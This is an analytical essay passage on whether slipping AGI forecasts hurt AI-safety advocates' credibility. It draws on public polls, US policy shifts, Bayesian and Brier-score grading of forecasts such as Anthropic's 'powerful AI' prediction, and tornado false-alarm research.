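In early 2025 a writer who shares the advocates' worries looked for their failed predictions. The writer began with the documents that critics tend to cite: the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from the same year, and an article in *TIME* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development. None includes a date for a catastrophe. Hinton had said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast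 a failure before 2043. The writer also asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had proved false, and nobody supplied one.

Some examples in the replies resembled false alarms. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for AI models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations, arguing that they could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Developers had already released models trained with more computation than that. One reply said that the protest group StopAI had once demanded the deletion of all models above the same threshold, though the person who wrote the reply couldn't confirm this. Several people mentioned GPT-2, which OpenAI at first held back as too dangerous to release, but the company's stated worry was misuse such as disinformation. In a comment below the published article, a researcher complained that a popular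 anonymous account had exaggerated his team's laboratory results to suggest that an AI had tried to escape in the wild.

The search was informal, the writer's followers mostly agreed with the writer, and fewer than 10,000 people saw the request. But critics had an easy opportunity to embarrass the movement, and none cited a dated prediction by an advocate. At least up to early 2025, the charge looks weak if it means that prominent advocates predicted a catastrophe by dates that then passed.

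The writer attributed most of the remaining examples to people confusing precautions with predictions. Someone may want rules for models of a certain size while thinking there is only a small chance that such models are dangerous. This distinction is correct, but it may not protect anyone's reputation. An official who remembers campaigners asking for limits on models that turned out to be harmless may well feel they heard a false alarm. Roose was describing this kind of impression, which people can form even when no prediction has failed. The writer also accepted that the charge would become fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity did not appear within at most ten years.

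### Polls before and after

No published study seems to isolate the effect of slipping dates on trust. To measure it, a pollster would have to ask people how much they trust those who warn about AI, both before and after a well-known forecast changes. Pollsters in this period asked related questions instead.

The closest evidence is about trust in experts. Before GPT-5 came out, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, and that these views did not improve significantly between 2024 and 2025. The main reason was a belief that AI research was causing unintended consequences. Respondents were worried about recklessness, which is close to the opposite of complaining that experts exaggerate the danger.

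Two later polls found no sign of a collapse in trust, though neither has an earlier figure for comparison. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. A fifth trusted nobody, while the sources others trusted included AI researchers at universities and non-profits. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it is not a neutral source. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) asked whom people trusted to make decisions about AI. Independent scientists came first, with 54% of people trusting them "a lot" or "some". Only 13% trusted the heads of AI companies "a lot", and 34% did not trust them at all.

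The data on concern about AI are better because Pew has asked the same question every year since 2021. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026. The figure had been 50% in mid-2025, shortly before GPT-5, so it barely changed over the episode. Concern rose from 47% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 52% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The only large increase in the overall figure was from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023.

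Fear of extinction is harder to track. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, a rise not much larger than the sampling error. A later YouGov survey put the figure at 41%, but it asked about "a technology" rather than AI, so the results can't be combined to show a trend. In October 2025, two months after GPT-5, 48.6% of respondents to a University of Wisconsin survey rated AI as very or extremely risky for society. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same level among Republicans, Democrats and independents. If Sacks and Krishnan had persuaded their own side that the danger was imaginary, Republicans should have been noticeably less worried.

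The public also did not come to think that AI was slowing down. In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll released in March, a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected.

These figures make it unlikely that the slipping dates greatly reduced public concern. They don't show that advocates kept their credibility, because people may worry about AI for reasons unrelated to anyone's forecast, such as job losses. McClain and Park also found that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Other surveys are even less direct measures of advocates' credibility. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 31% to 27% in a year, and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* tracks trust in the technology itself.

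The advocates' larger problem with the public may be that people believe them but carry on as before. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

National polls also can't detect a loss of credibility among a few hundred officials and their staff, who influence AI policy much more than the average respondent. No published poll appears to cover them, so the best available evidence is what governments did.

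### What governments did

The main change in the US government's policy on AI safety came before the predicted dates slipped, which suggests that missed dates did not cause it. Donald Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety testing on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In June the government removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. All three events happened before GPT-5 was released, and the first two happened before AI 2027 was published.

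The December 2025 executive order limiting state regulation of AI is a better candidate. The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* calls Krishnan instrumental in crafting it, and he had already declared imminent AGI disproven. His view of timelines may have made the decision easier. But there is no sign that the order cited a missed forecast, and Republicans in Congress had tried to block state AI laws before GPT-5 came out. The month after GPT-5's launch, California passed SB 53, which Obsolete describes as the first major American AI safety bill.

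Federal policy then moved the other way, and by May 2026 the White House was discussing a formal government review of new AI models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Anthropic's Mythos model, which officials considered a national security risk because it was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems. The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Schwartz, reporting for The Information, also blames staff turnover, turf battles and clashing views for upsetting the administration's plans to avoid regulation. Sacks had by then left his post as AI czar for a seat on an advisory council.

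There is little evidence that slipping dates changed any decision by officials. The administration dismissed AI safety before the forecasts slipped, and it took some of the concerns seriously again while Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still later than it had been when AI 2027 came out. The slips may have given officials a convenient argument, and advocates may have lost some meetings and allies that no public record would show.

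### Calling it too early

When Sacks and Krishnan said in August 2025 that short timelines were wrong, they were making their own forecast about the next few years, and it has looked worse since. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues returned their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Those forecasts rely heavily on METR's uncertain estimate and may have to change again.

The evidence in 2025 did not settle the matter, although Krishnan thought it had. He was right if he meant only that AGI would not arrive within a few months. Sacks at least wrote that things could change. Marcus made a longer-term prediction, that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

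## How much should a passed date count against a forecaster?

Most careful forecasts are probabilities, so an uneventful year counts against them only to a degree. How much depends on what the forecaster and those who disagreed predicted. Sriram Krishnan treated the forecasts as either true or false when he called imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" in August 2025.

### What a quiet 2027 would be worth

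Suppose a forecaster gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gave 5%. The forecaster therefore gave a 60% chance that it would not arrive by then, and the sceptic gave 95%. If 2027 ends without AGI, the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, which favours the sceptic. A ratio of 1 would favour neither of them.

If a reader initially thought the two were equally likely to have the right figure, multiplying those even odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 0.63 to 1. The reader should now think there is a 39% chance that the forecaster had the right figure, down from 50%. Had AGI arrived, the ratio would have been 0.40/0.05, or 8 to 1 in the forecaster's favour, and that chance would have risen to 89%.

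Someone who had said 95% would do much worse after a quiet 2027. They gave only a 5% chance to what happened, so a reader who started out 50% confident in them over the sceptic should now be only 5% confident.

The Brier score can also grade a forecast without comparing it to a rival's. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

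| Stated chance of AGI by end of 2027 | Confidence in this person against the sceptic if nothing arrives | The same if AGI arrives | Brier score if nothing arrives | Brier score if AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the sceptic) | – | – | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 40% | 39% | 89% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

The Brier score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is *p* but states *q*, they should expect a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*.

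The same arithmetic applies to real forecasts. The AI 2027 forecasters now give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows down. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that one of these forecasters and a sceptic who said 5% are equally likely to be right. If the AI doesn't arrive by then, the reader should lower the forecaster's share from 50% to 41% if the forecast was 35%, and to 27% if it was 65%.

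Few readers start at even odds. Someone who trusted the 40% forecaster four times as much as the sceptic, perhaps because of a good record, should still trust them about two and a half times as much after one miss. If five separate 40% forecasts all fail against a 5% sceptic, a reader who started at even odds should end at about ten to one against the forecaster. The forecasts must be separate because a forecaster who repeats the same 2027 forecast in three interviews has missed only once.

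Quiet years are much weaker evidence against warnings of unlikely events. Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%. After a year without a takeover, a reader who had thought those two figures equally likely to be right should lower their confidence in the 10% figure from 50% to 48%. If the two figures stayed the same every year, it would take about 24 quiet years for the odds against the 10% figure to reach ten to one.

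### An honest median can keep moving later

An AGI forecast that always stays five years away can be consistent, although people often mock forecasters for it. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is waiting on a discovery that could come at any time, with a chance of about 13% each year. The chance of going five years without it is 0.87⁵, or about a half, so the median is five years away. If a year passes with no discovery and no other news, the chance for the next year is still 13%, and the median is five years away again.

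| Forecast at the start of | Median date | Chance of arrival by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | end of 2029 | 50% |
| 2026 | end of 2030 | 43% |
| 2027 | end of 2031 | 34% |
| 2028 | end of 2032 | 24% |
| 2029 | end of 2033 | 13% |

By the forecaster's own figures, there is a one in four chance that this will go on for ten years.

An honest forecaster can still be wrong, and each year without AGI is evidence against them. If a reader starts at even odds between this forecaster and a sceptic who gives AGI a 1% chance each year, ten years without AGI should lower the reader's probability that the forecaster is right to about 22%. It is a mistake to also count each shift in the forecaster's median as a separate failure.

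The defence also works only for a forecaster who expects a discovery at an unpredictable time. Someone who extrapolates a steady trend towards a threshold should see the date get nearer as the trend climbs. If their median stays five years away, either the trend has slowed or they have raised the threshold, and they should say which.

### How to tell when revisions are biased

Bias is easier to check for by following the probability of one fixed event instead of the median. In the last column of the table, the probability that AGI arrives by the end of 2029 falls every year. But at the start of 2025, the forecaster sees a 13% chance that AGI arrives that year, which would raise this probability to 100%, and an 87% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 43%. The weighted average is 50%, the same as the current forecast. An honest forecaster can expect to revise, but not in a particular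 direction on average. If they could predict the direction, they should have changed the forecast already.

The first step is to take the old forecast, rule out the dates that have passed, scale up the remaining probabilities to total 100%, and compare the new forecast with the result. Any difference comes from news or a change of mind. Over many revisions, these differences should average out to about zero. If an outsider can reliably predict the direction of the next difference, the forecaster is biased, or at least slow to react.

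Kokotajlo's revisions after AI 2027 show how the first step works. His median for AGI moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026. If the chance of AGI arriving were the same each year, nine months without it would move the median only nine months later. Most of the rest came from Kokotajlo changing his mind, which fits with the AI Futures Project having built a new model. His forecasts moved earlier again in 2026, so his recent revisions haven't all gone in the same direction.

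Eli Lifland's older record looks more like a bias towards dates that were too late. Between 2021 and April 2025 he revised his AGI median five times, each time to an earlier date, when the passing of time alone should have pushed it later. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of all five going the same way. That's weak evidence, because five revisions is a small sample and it is easy to find a run after looking at the data. His next two revisions were to later dates.

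Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, revises his forecasts in a form that is easier to check. In April 2026, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30% (Greenblatt, 2026, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*). Because the deadline stayed fixed, a few more months without automation would have lowered the figure slightly, so the increase must come from new evidence or a new interpretation of the evidence. He warned that his guesses were rather unstable.

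### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

Readers can't judge how much a passed date should count against a forecaster if they can't tell what the forecaster predicted. Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 is an example of this problem, because the company published it several times with different degrees of confidence.

In March 2025 Anthropic wrote on its website that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, citing an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the essay, Amodei had written only that it could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In a document sent to the White House, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that it "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

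The milestone was clearer than most. Powerful AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in every way a person can, work on its own for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. But people could still disagree about what a system must do in practice to meet this description.

Greenblatt tried to settle this in November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

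- run AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would
- do virtually all the remote scientific research work at almost any single company
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

If AI plainly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would count the forecast as false. He gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. For the sake of argument, he assumed Anthropic meant about a 50% chance.

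With those two figures, a reader who starts at even odds should drop to 35% for Anthropic after a failure, or favour the company by about eight to one after a success. If Anthropic's "could" meant only a 25% chance, the reader would drop to just 44% after a failure. The company can therefore get attention for a strong claim but be judged as if it had made a weak one, whether or not it means to. Greenblatt wrote that nobody should update too much on one failed 50% forecast, but that its proponents should admit the failure.

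### Checkpoints before the deadline

Greenblatt didn't want to wait until July 2027, so he worked out what should happen earlier if Anthropic was right. He compressed the timeline of the AI 2027 scenario to about 60% of its length, so that it reached powerful AI in March 2027, and noted when each stage would then occur. The speed-ups below are for research engineers, who write and run the code for AI experiments.

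| Date | Greenblatt's timeline consistent with Anthropic's forecast |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Engineers about 1.3 times as fast |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI fully or virtually fully automates research engineering |
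| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

He expected far slower progress himself, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. He also said in advance that he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15% if engineers were about three times as fast by June 2026 and AI was completing multi-week tasks.

In the summer, it was hard to tell whether AI had reached the June checkpoint. Lifland and colleagues collected several estimates in August. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff had reported an average speed-up of four times. Kokotajlo thought programmers were about twice as fast. Greenblatt's private estimate, for AI research labour more broadly, was 1.7 times. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. The survey would put Anthropic ahead of the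 checkpoint, and the other estimates would put it behind. Greenblatt evidently thought the survey result mattered a lot, since 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a later post in which he said he would greatly shorten his timelines if Anthropic's Mythos model had really made its staff four times as productive.

METR's November estimate makes Anthropic's forecast look less far-fetched. In 2025 Greenblatt estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and his co-authors calculated from METR's figures that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by 70%. On Greenblatt's conversion, that would mean engineers were already about ten times as fast, well past the September checkpoint. But METR's estimate is uncertain, and AI may also be helping with other parts of research, in which case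 the conversion doesn't apply.

Some of Greenblatt's own expectations have already proved too slow. He cited a trend that implied AI would complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time at the end of 2026, but according to Todd it did so in April. He also expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach around $100 billion by May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that in July 2026. Neither result shows that powerful AI will arrive by July 2027, which would require much more progress.

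### What Anthropic has said since

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* noticed that Anthropic's forecast had grown firmer in early 2025 and then disappeared from the company's posts for a while. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly that view.

Amodei's wording has been looser since then. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away" or considerably further out. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if the scaling laws, by which AI improves predictably with more computing power, held for "only a year or two longer".

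Counted from publication, the January essay points to 2027 or the start of 2028, which allows for early 2027 but doesn't commit him to it. The June essay points slightly later, to between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The period in a phrase like "a year or two" also restarts each time somebody uses it, so it never becomes a passed date. That may be honest, for the reasons given above, but a reader can only check the forecast by writing down the calendar year each time.

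### When the definition moves

A forecaster can also avoid being counted wrong by changing what the forecast meant. Amodei has not done this with "powerful AI", since his January essay repeats the definition he gave in 2024.

Amodei's missed forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 shouldn't count as a late success. In June 2026 he wrote that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, but that is a smaller share at a smaller group of companies, nine months after the forecast's date. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of progress. Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic employees reported being only 20% to 40% faster in 2025, although AI was already writing a good deal of their code.

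Definitions of AGI can become looser or stricter. A company can declare that the AGI era has begun while its system falls short of the definition in its own charter, and a sceptic can decide after each advance that AGI requires something more. *2025 in AI predictions* argues that "AGI" becomes less useful as a term over time, so forecasters need to say more exactly what they mean.

Even a specific milestone can be hard to judge. In January 2026, the Planned Obsolescence blog's author predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) says that the prediction seemed to have clearly failed after a flurry of AI proofs in the summer, but that on a closer look it was "a bit more ambiguous". Readers should score a forecast by the definition that came with it, and give neither credit nor blame if that definition is too vague.

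### When people slow down

A conditional forecast is about what will happen if something else happens first. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the condition isn't met, the forecast can't be scored. For AI timelines, the usual condition is that nobody deliberately slows development.

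This condition is sensible because the forecast may itself cause a slowdown. If governments read a warning about 2027 and halt the largest training runs, AGI may not arrive that year. Given the halt, both the forecaster and the sceptic would have expected no AGI in 2027, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and a reader could learn almost nothing from the passed date about which of them was right.

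A forecaster who predicts AGI by a given date if nobody slows down can always claim afterwards that people did. Publishing an overall probability as well limits this. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance if nobody slows down, a 10% chance if somebody does, and a 70% chance that nobody will. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. If there is a slowdown and no AGI, the 60% forecast is void, but the 45% forecast still counts. The forecaster should also say beforehand how large a slowdown has to be to void the 60% forecast.

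Anthropic's recent actions are a good test of that. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and that companies must improve it more slowly. In November, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing was infeasible and undesirable, but that slowing down was necessary.

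Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

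Six weeks may matter a great deal in a race, but it is a small part of a forecast Anthropic made two years ahead. It might excuse missing July 2027 by a month or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once AI starts improving itself, there would be six more generations of Claude before one reached the dangerous level. The waits would total 84 days, and other work could continue during them.

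Anthropic has also sped up overall. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts METR's estimate that the pace had doubled with Amodei's calls to slow down. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027 and nothing larger has changed, a deliberate slowdown would be a poor explanation. A binding law or an agreement between companies that held back training for a year would explain the delay much better.

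### Todd's scorecard

Judging forecasters fairly requires many forecasts on questions with clear answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts", so they collected such forecasts every month from 339 experts in industry, academia and elsewhere.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, and he joined the panel that August. In October 2026 he compared his own and other people's forecasts with about 18 months of progress. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro test difficult mathematics and programming.

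| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026; most others lower | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
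| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months. For three of Todd's formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his range, and the two that missed predicted much slower progress than occurred. He also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem by the end of 2027, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86 on that forecast.

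Todd calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, citing its authors' own grading. It underestimated how much the largest AI company would be earning in September 2026, predicting $38 billion a year when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd wrote the scorecard before the year was over, so it probably makes forecasters look slower than they were. If someone predicts a score for the end of 2026 and AI beats it in April, we already know the forecast was too slow, but we can't know that a forecast was too fast until the end of December. Todd's own prediction that leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in revenue may turn out to be too fast.

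The results aren't independent either. Todd says he was unsure in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, and it did. Anyone who expected it to fade would have underestimated progress on nearly every test, so six misses are closer to one or two independent ones. Most of the measures are also test scores and revenue, but most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

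Forecasters did better in other scorings. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7%. The larger misses were again underestimates of AI progress. The clearest was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters also expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and a correction after publication raised the result to 72.6%.

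An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that people in a forecasting tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on tests but overestimated growth in computing power and research output. A ranking of forecasters therefore depends a good deal on which questions they are asked.

These scorings make it hard to argue that people who expected rapid progress have a worse record than those who expected slow progress, though none of them shows who is right about AGI.

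### Why slow forecasts escape blame

A sceptic who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by a certain date, and then sees it arrive, gets the same Brier score as an enthusiast who says 95% and sees the date pass without it. In public the enthusiast seems to get most of the blame, though nobody appears to have measured this.

Critics can easily check a forecast with a near date once that date passes. When AI researchers forecast a mathematical breakthrough for around 2054 and it came 28 years early, there was no missed deadline for critics to write about. The forecast was also the median answer of over 1,000 people, so there was no particular person to embarrass. Many sceptics give no date or probability at all, and a remark that AGI "isn't close" is difficult to score even after the fact.

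People who track forecasts tend to look for bold claims. All five forecasts that the AI Forecast Ledger had settled by August 2026 were predictions that AI would do something. A list of only such predictions leaves out people who wrongly said AI wouldn't do something.

Caution also looks responsible when a forecast is made. Many readers accused Todd of repeating company hype in his March 2025 article, though several of its figures for the end of 2026 turned out too low. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict the progress in mathematics that followed. Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy", but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

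## Do people stop heeding warnings after false alarms?

One quiet year should, by the rules of probability, lower a reader's confidence in a careful forecaster only a little. Most people don't reason that way, and many AI safety advocates fear that the public will stop listening. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms reduce people's trust or their response to the next warning. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI timelines. The closest evidence comes from warnings about tornadoes, hurricanes and volcanoes, which officials issue often enough for researchers to study the effects of false alarms.

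The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory. In experiments published in 1984, he began with a simple threat and added complexity until he could study how fear, self-protection and task performance affected one another. He found fairly strong and reliable false alarm effects. Later researchers tested machine alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The students responded to the alarms roughly in proportion to how likely they thought a real problem was.

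Weather forecasters track false alarms with the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that the event did not follow:

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

If an office issues 100 tornado warnings and a tornado follows 25 of them, its false alarm ratio is 75%, which is about the American average. The ratio doesn't count tornadoes that arrive without a warning, so an office can often lower it by issuing fewer warnings.

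A high false alarm ratio doesn't by itself make it sensible to ignore warnings. Taking shelter is worthwhile whenever the chance of being hit, multiplied by the loss that sheltering would prevent, is greater than the burden of sheltering. This test gives the same answer for every equally reliable warning, so people should shelter either every time or never. Someone who shelters for a quarter of warnings because a quarter are true is making a mistake.

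### From a false alarm to an ignored warning

For a false alarm to weaken the response to the next warning in the way the fable describes, four things have to happen:

1. **Noticing:** people realise that the event did not happen.
2. **Blame:** they hold the source responsible, rather than luck or the weather.
3. **Trust:** they believe the source less.
4. **Action:** they do less when the next warning comes.

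All four seem to have happened in Carnation, Washington, where the emergency siren repeatedly gave false alarms. A resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore". In a small town, everyone hears the siren and soon learns that there was no emergency.

Tornado warnings are much easier to forget. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks. When asked how frequent false alarms were on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. The official ratio did not predict people's answers after the researchers allowed for other factors. The National Weather Service had no system for telling the public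 that a warning had been false, or why.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people online in 12 southeastern states and also found no correlation between how frequent people thought false alarms were and the official false alarm ratio in their counties. On a scale from 0 to 100, people put the frequency at 39 on average, while the official ratio averaged about 87%.

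Both surveys may understate how much people notice, because their questions were about how *frequent* false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false. Someone whose county gets one warning a year can reasonably answer "rarely" even if every warning is false. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, compared survey answers with the official archives and found that people's impressions of accuracy partly reflected what had happened where they lived.

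People who notice a false alarm don't always blame the forecaster. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then failed to happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them thought forecasters had lied. Others meant a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said tornado false alarms don't exist. These definitions did not predict whether people took protective action, so the survey gives no direct evidence that blame changes behaviour. But in the University College London briefing note *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, Mackie (2023) advises agencies that people usually still respond to warnings after a single false alarm if the public understands why it happened.

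The evidence on trust is clearer. Ripberger and colleagues found that people who thought their warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. Ripberger and colleagues had presented earlier work on the same question at a 2013 conference, based on a survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. But a single survey can't establish whether the distrust or the perception of inaccuracy came first. People who already distrust forecasters may be more inclined to remember their mistakes.

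In a laboratory experiment, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*) had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones with the help of an automated aid. The more the students trusted the aid, the more they relied on it. But they also used a version that was right only 70% of the time, which the experimenters had designed to be worse at the task than the students themselves, so people can keep following a poor source of advice for quite a while.

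### What people did when the next warning came

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. They allowed for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. But they had no data on whether anyone had ignored a warning, and some areas may have storms that are both harder to forecast and more dangerous for other reasons.

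Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had actually done. They estimated that when a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. They believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence linking the ratio to behaviour, but they urged significant caution. Only 11% of the households they tried gave an interview. The official ratio also varied only between the places they studied, so the effective sample for this question was closer to 17 observations than 804.

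Another odd result in their study is that people's impression of how often false alarms occurred made no significant difference to what they did. If the cry-wolf effect happens because people notice false alarms and blame whoever issued them, that impression should matter more than a government statistic that residents have never seen. Perhaps people learn from repeated experience without keeping count, or the 17 places differed in some other way.

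Lim and colleagues found no sign that a high official false-alarm ratio discouraged people from acting. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to report having taken action, which Lim and colleagues call puzzling. Someone who answered 60 on the frequency scale had odds of acting about 17% higher than someone who answered 40. One possible reason is that people who take warnings seriously also remember more of the false alarms.

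After a false alarm, 58% of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of them, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. They mostly reported relief and gratitude, with no significant rise in anger. The percentages are people's predictions of their own behavior, which are weaker evidence than how they behave.

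Two hurricanes in 1996 created something close to a natural experiment. People evacuated the South Carolina coast for Hurricane Bertha and again for Hurricane Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) presents research by Dow and Susan Cutter on whether the first evacuation affected the response to the second. Trainor and colleagues list the study among those that found no cry-wolf effect. However, it covers only one repeated evacuation, and a false alarm is unusually easy to forgive when the hurricane hits the next state, because people can see on television that the danger was real.

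### Why the findings conflict

The studies measured both false alarms and responses in different ways.

| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio was higher |
| Ripberger and colleagues | People's impression of accuracy | Stated response to a hypothetical warning | Less response, through lower trust |
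| Trainor and colleagues | Official ratio and people's impression | What people said they did, soon afterwards | Less action with a higher official ratio; no effect of impression |
| Lim and colleagues | Official ratio and people's impression | What people recalled doing | No effect of official ratio; more action with a higher impression |
| Dow and Cutter | One unneeded evacuation | Evacuation for the next hurricane | No cry-wolf effect |

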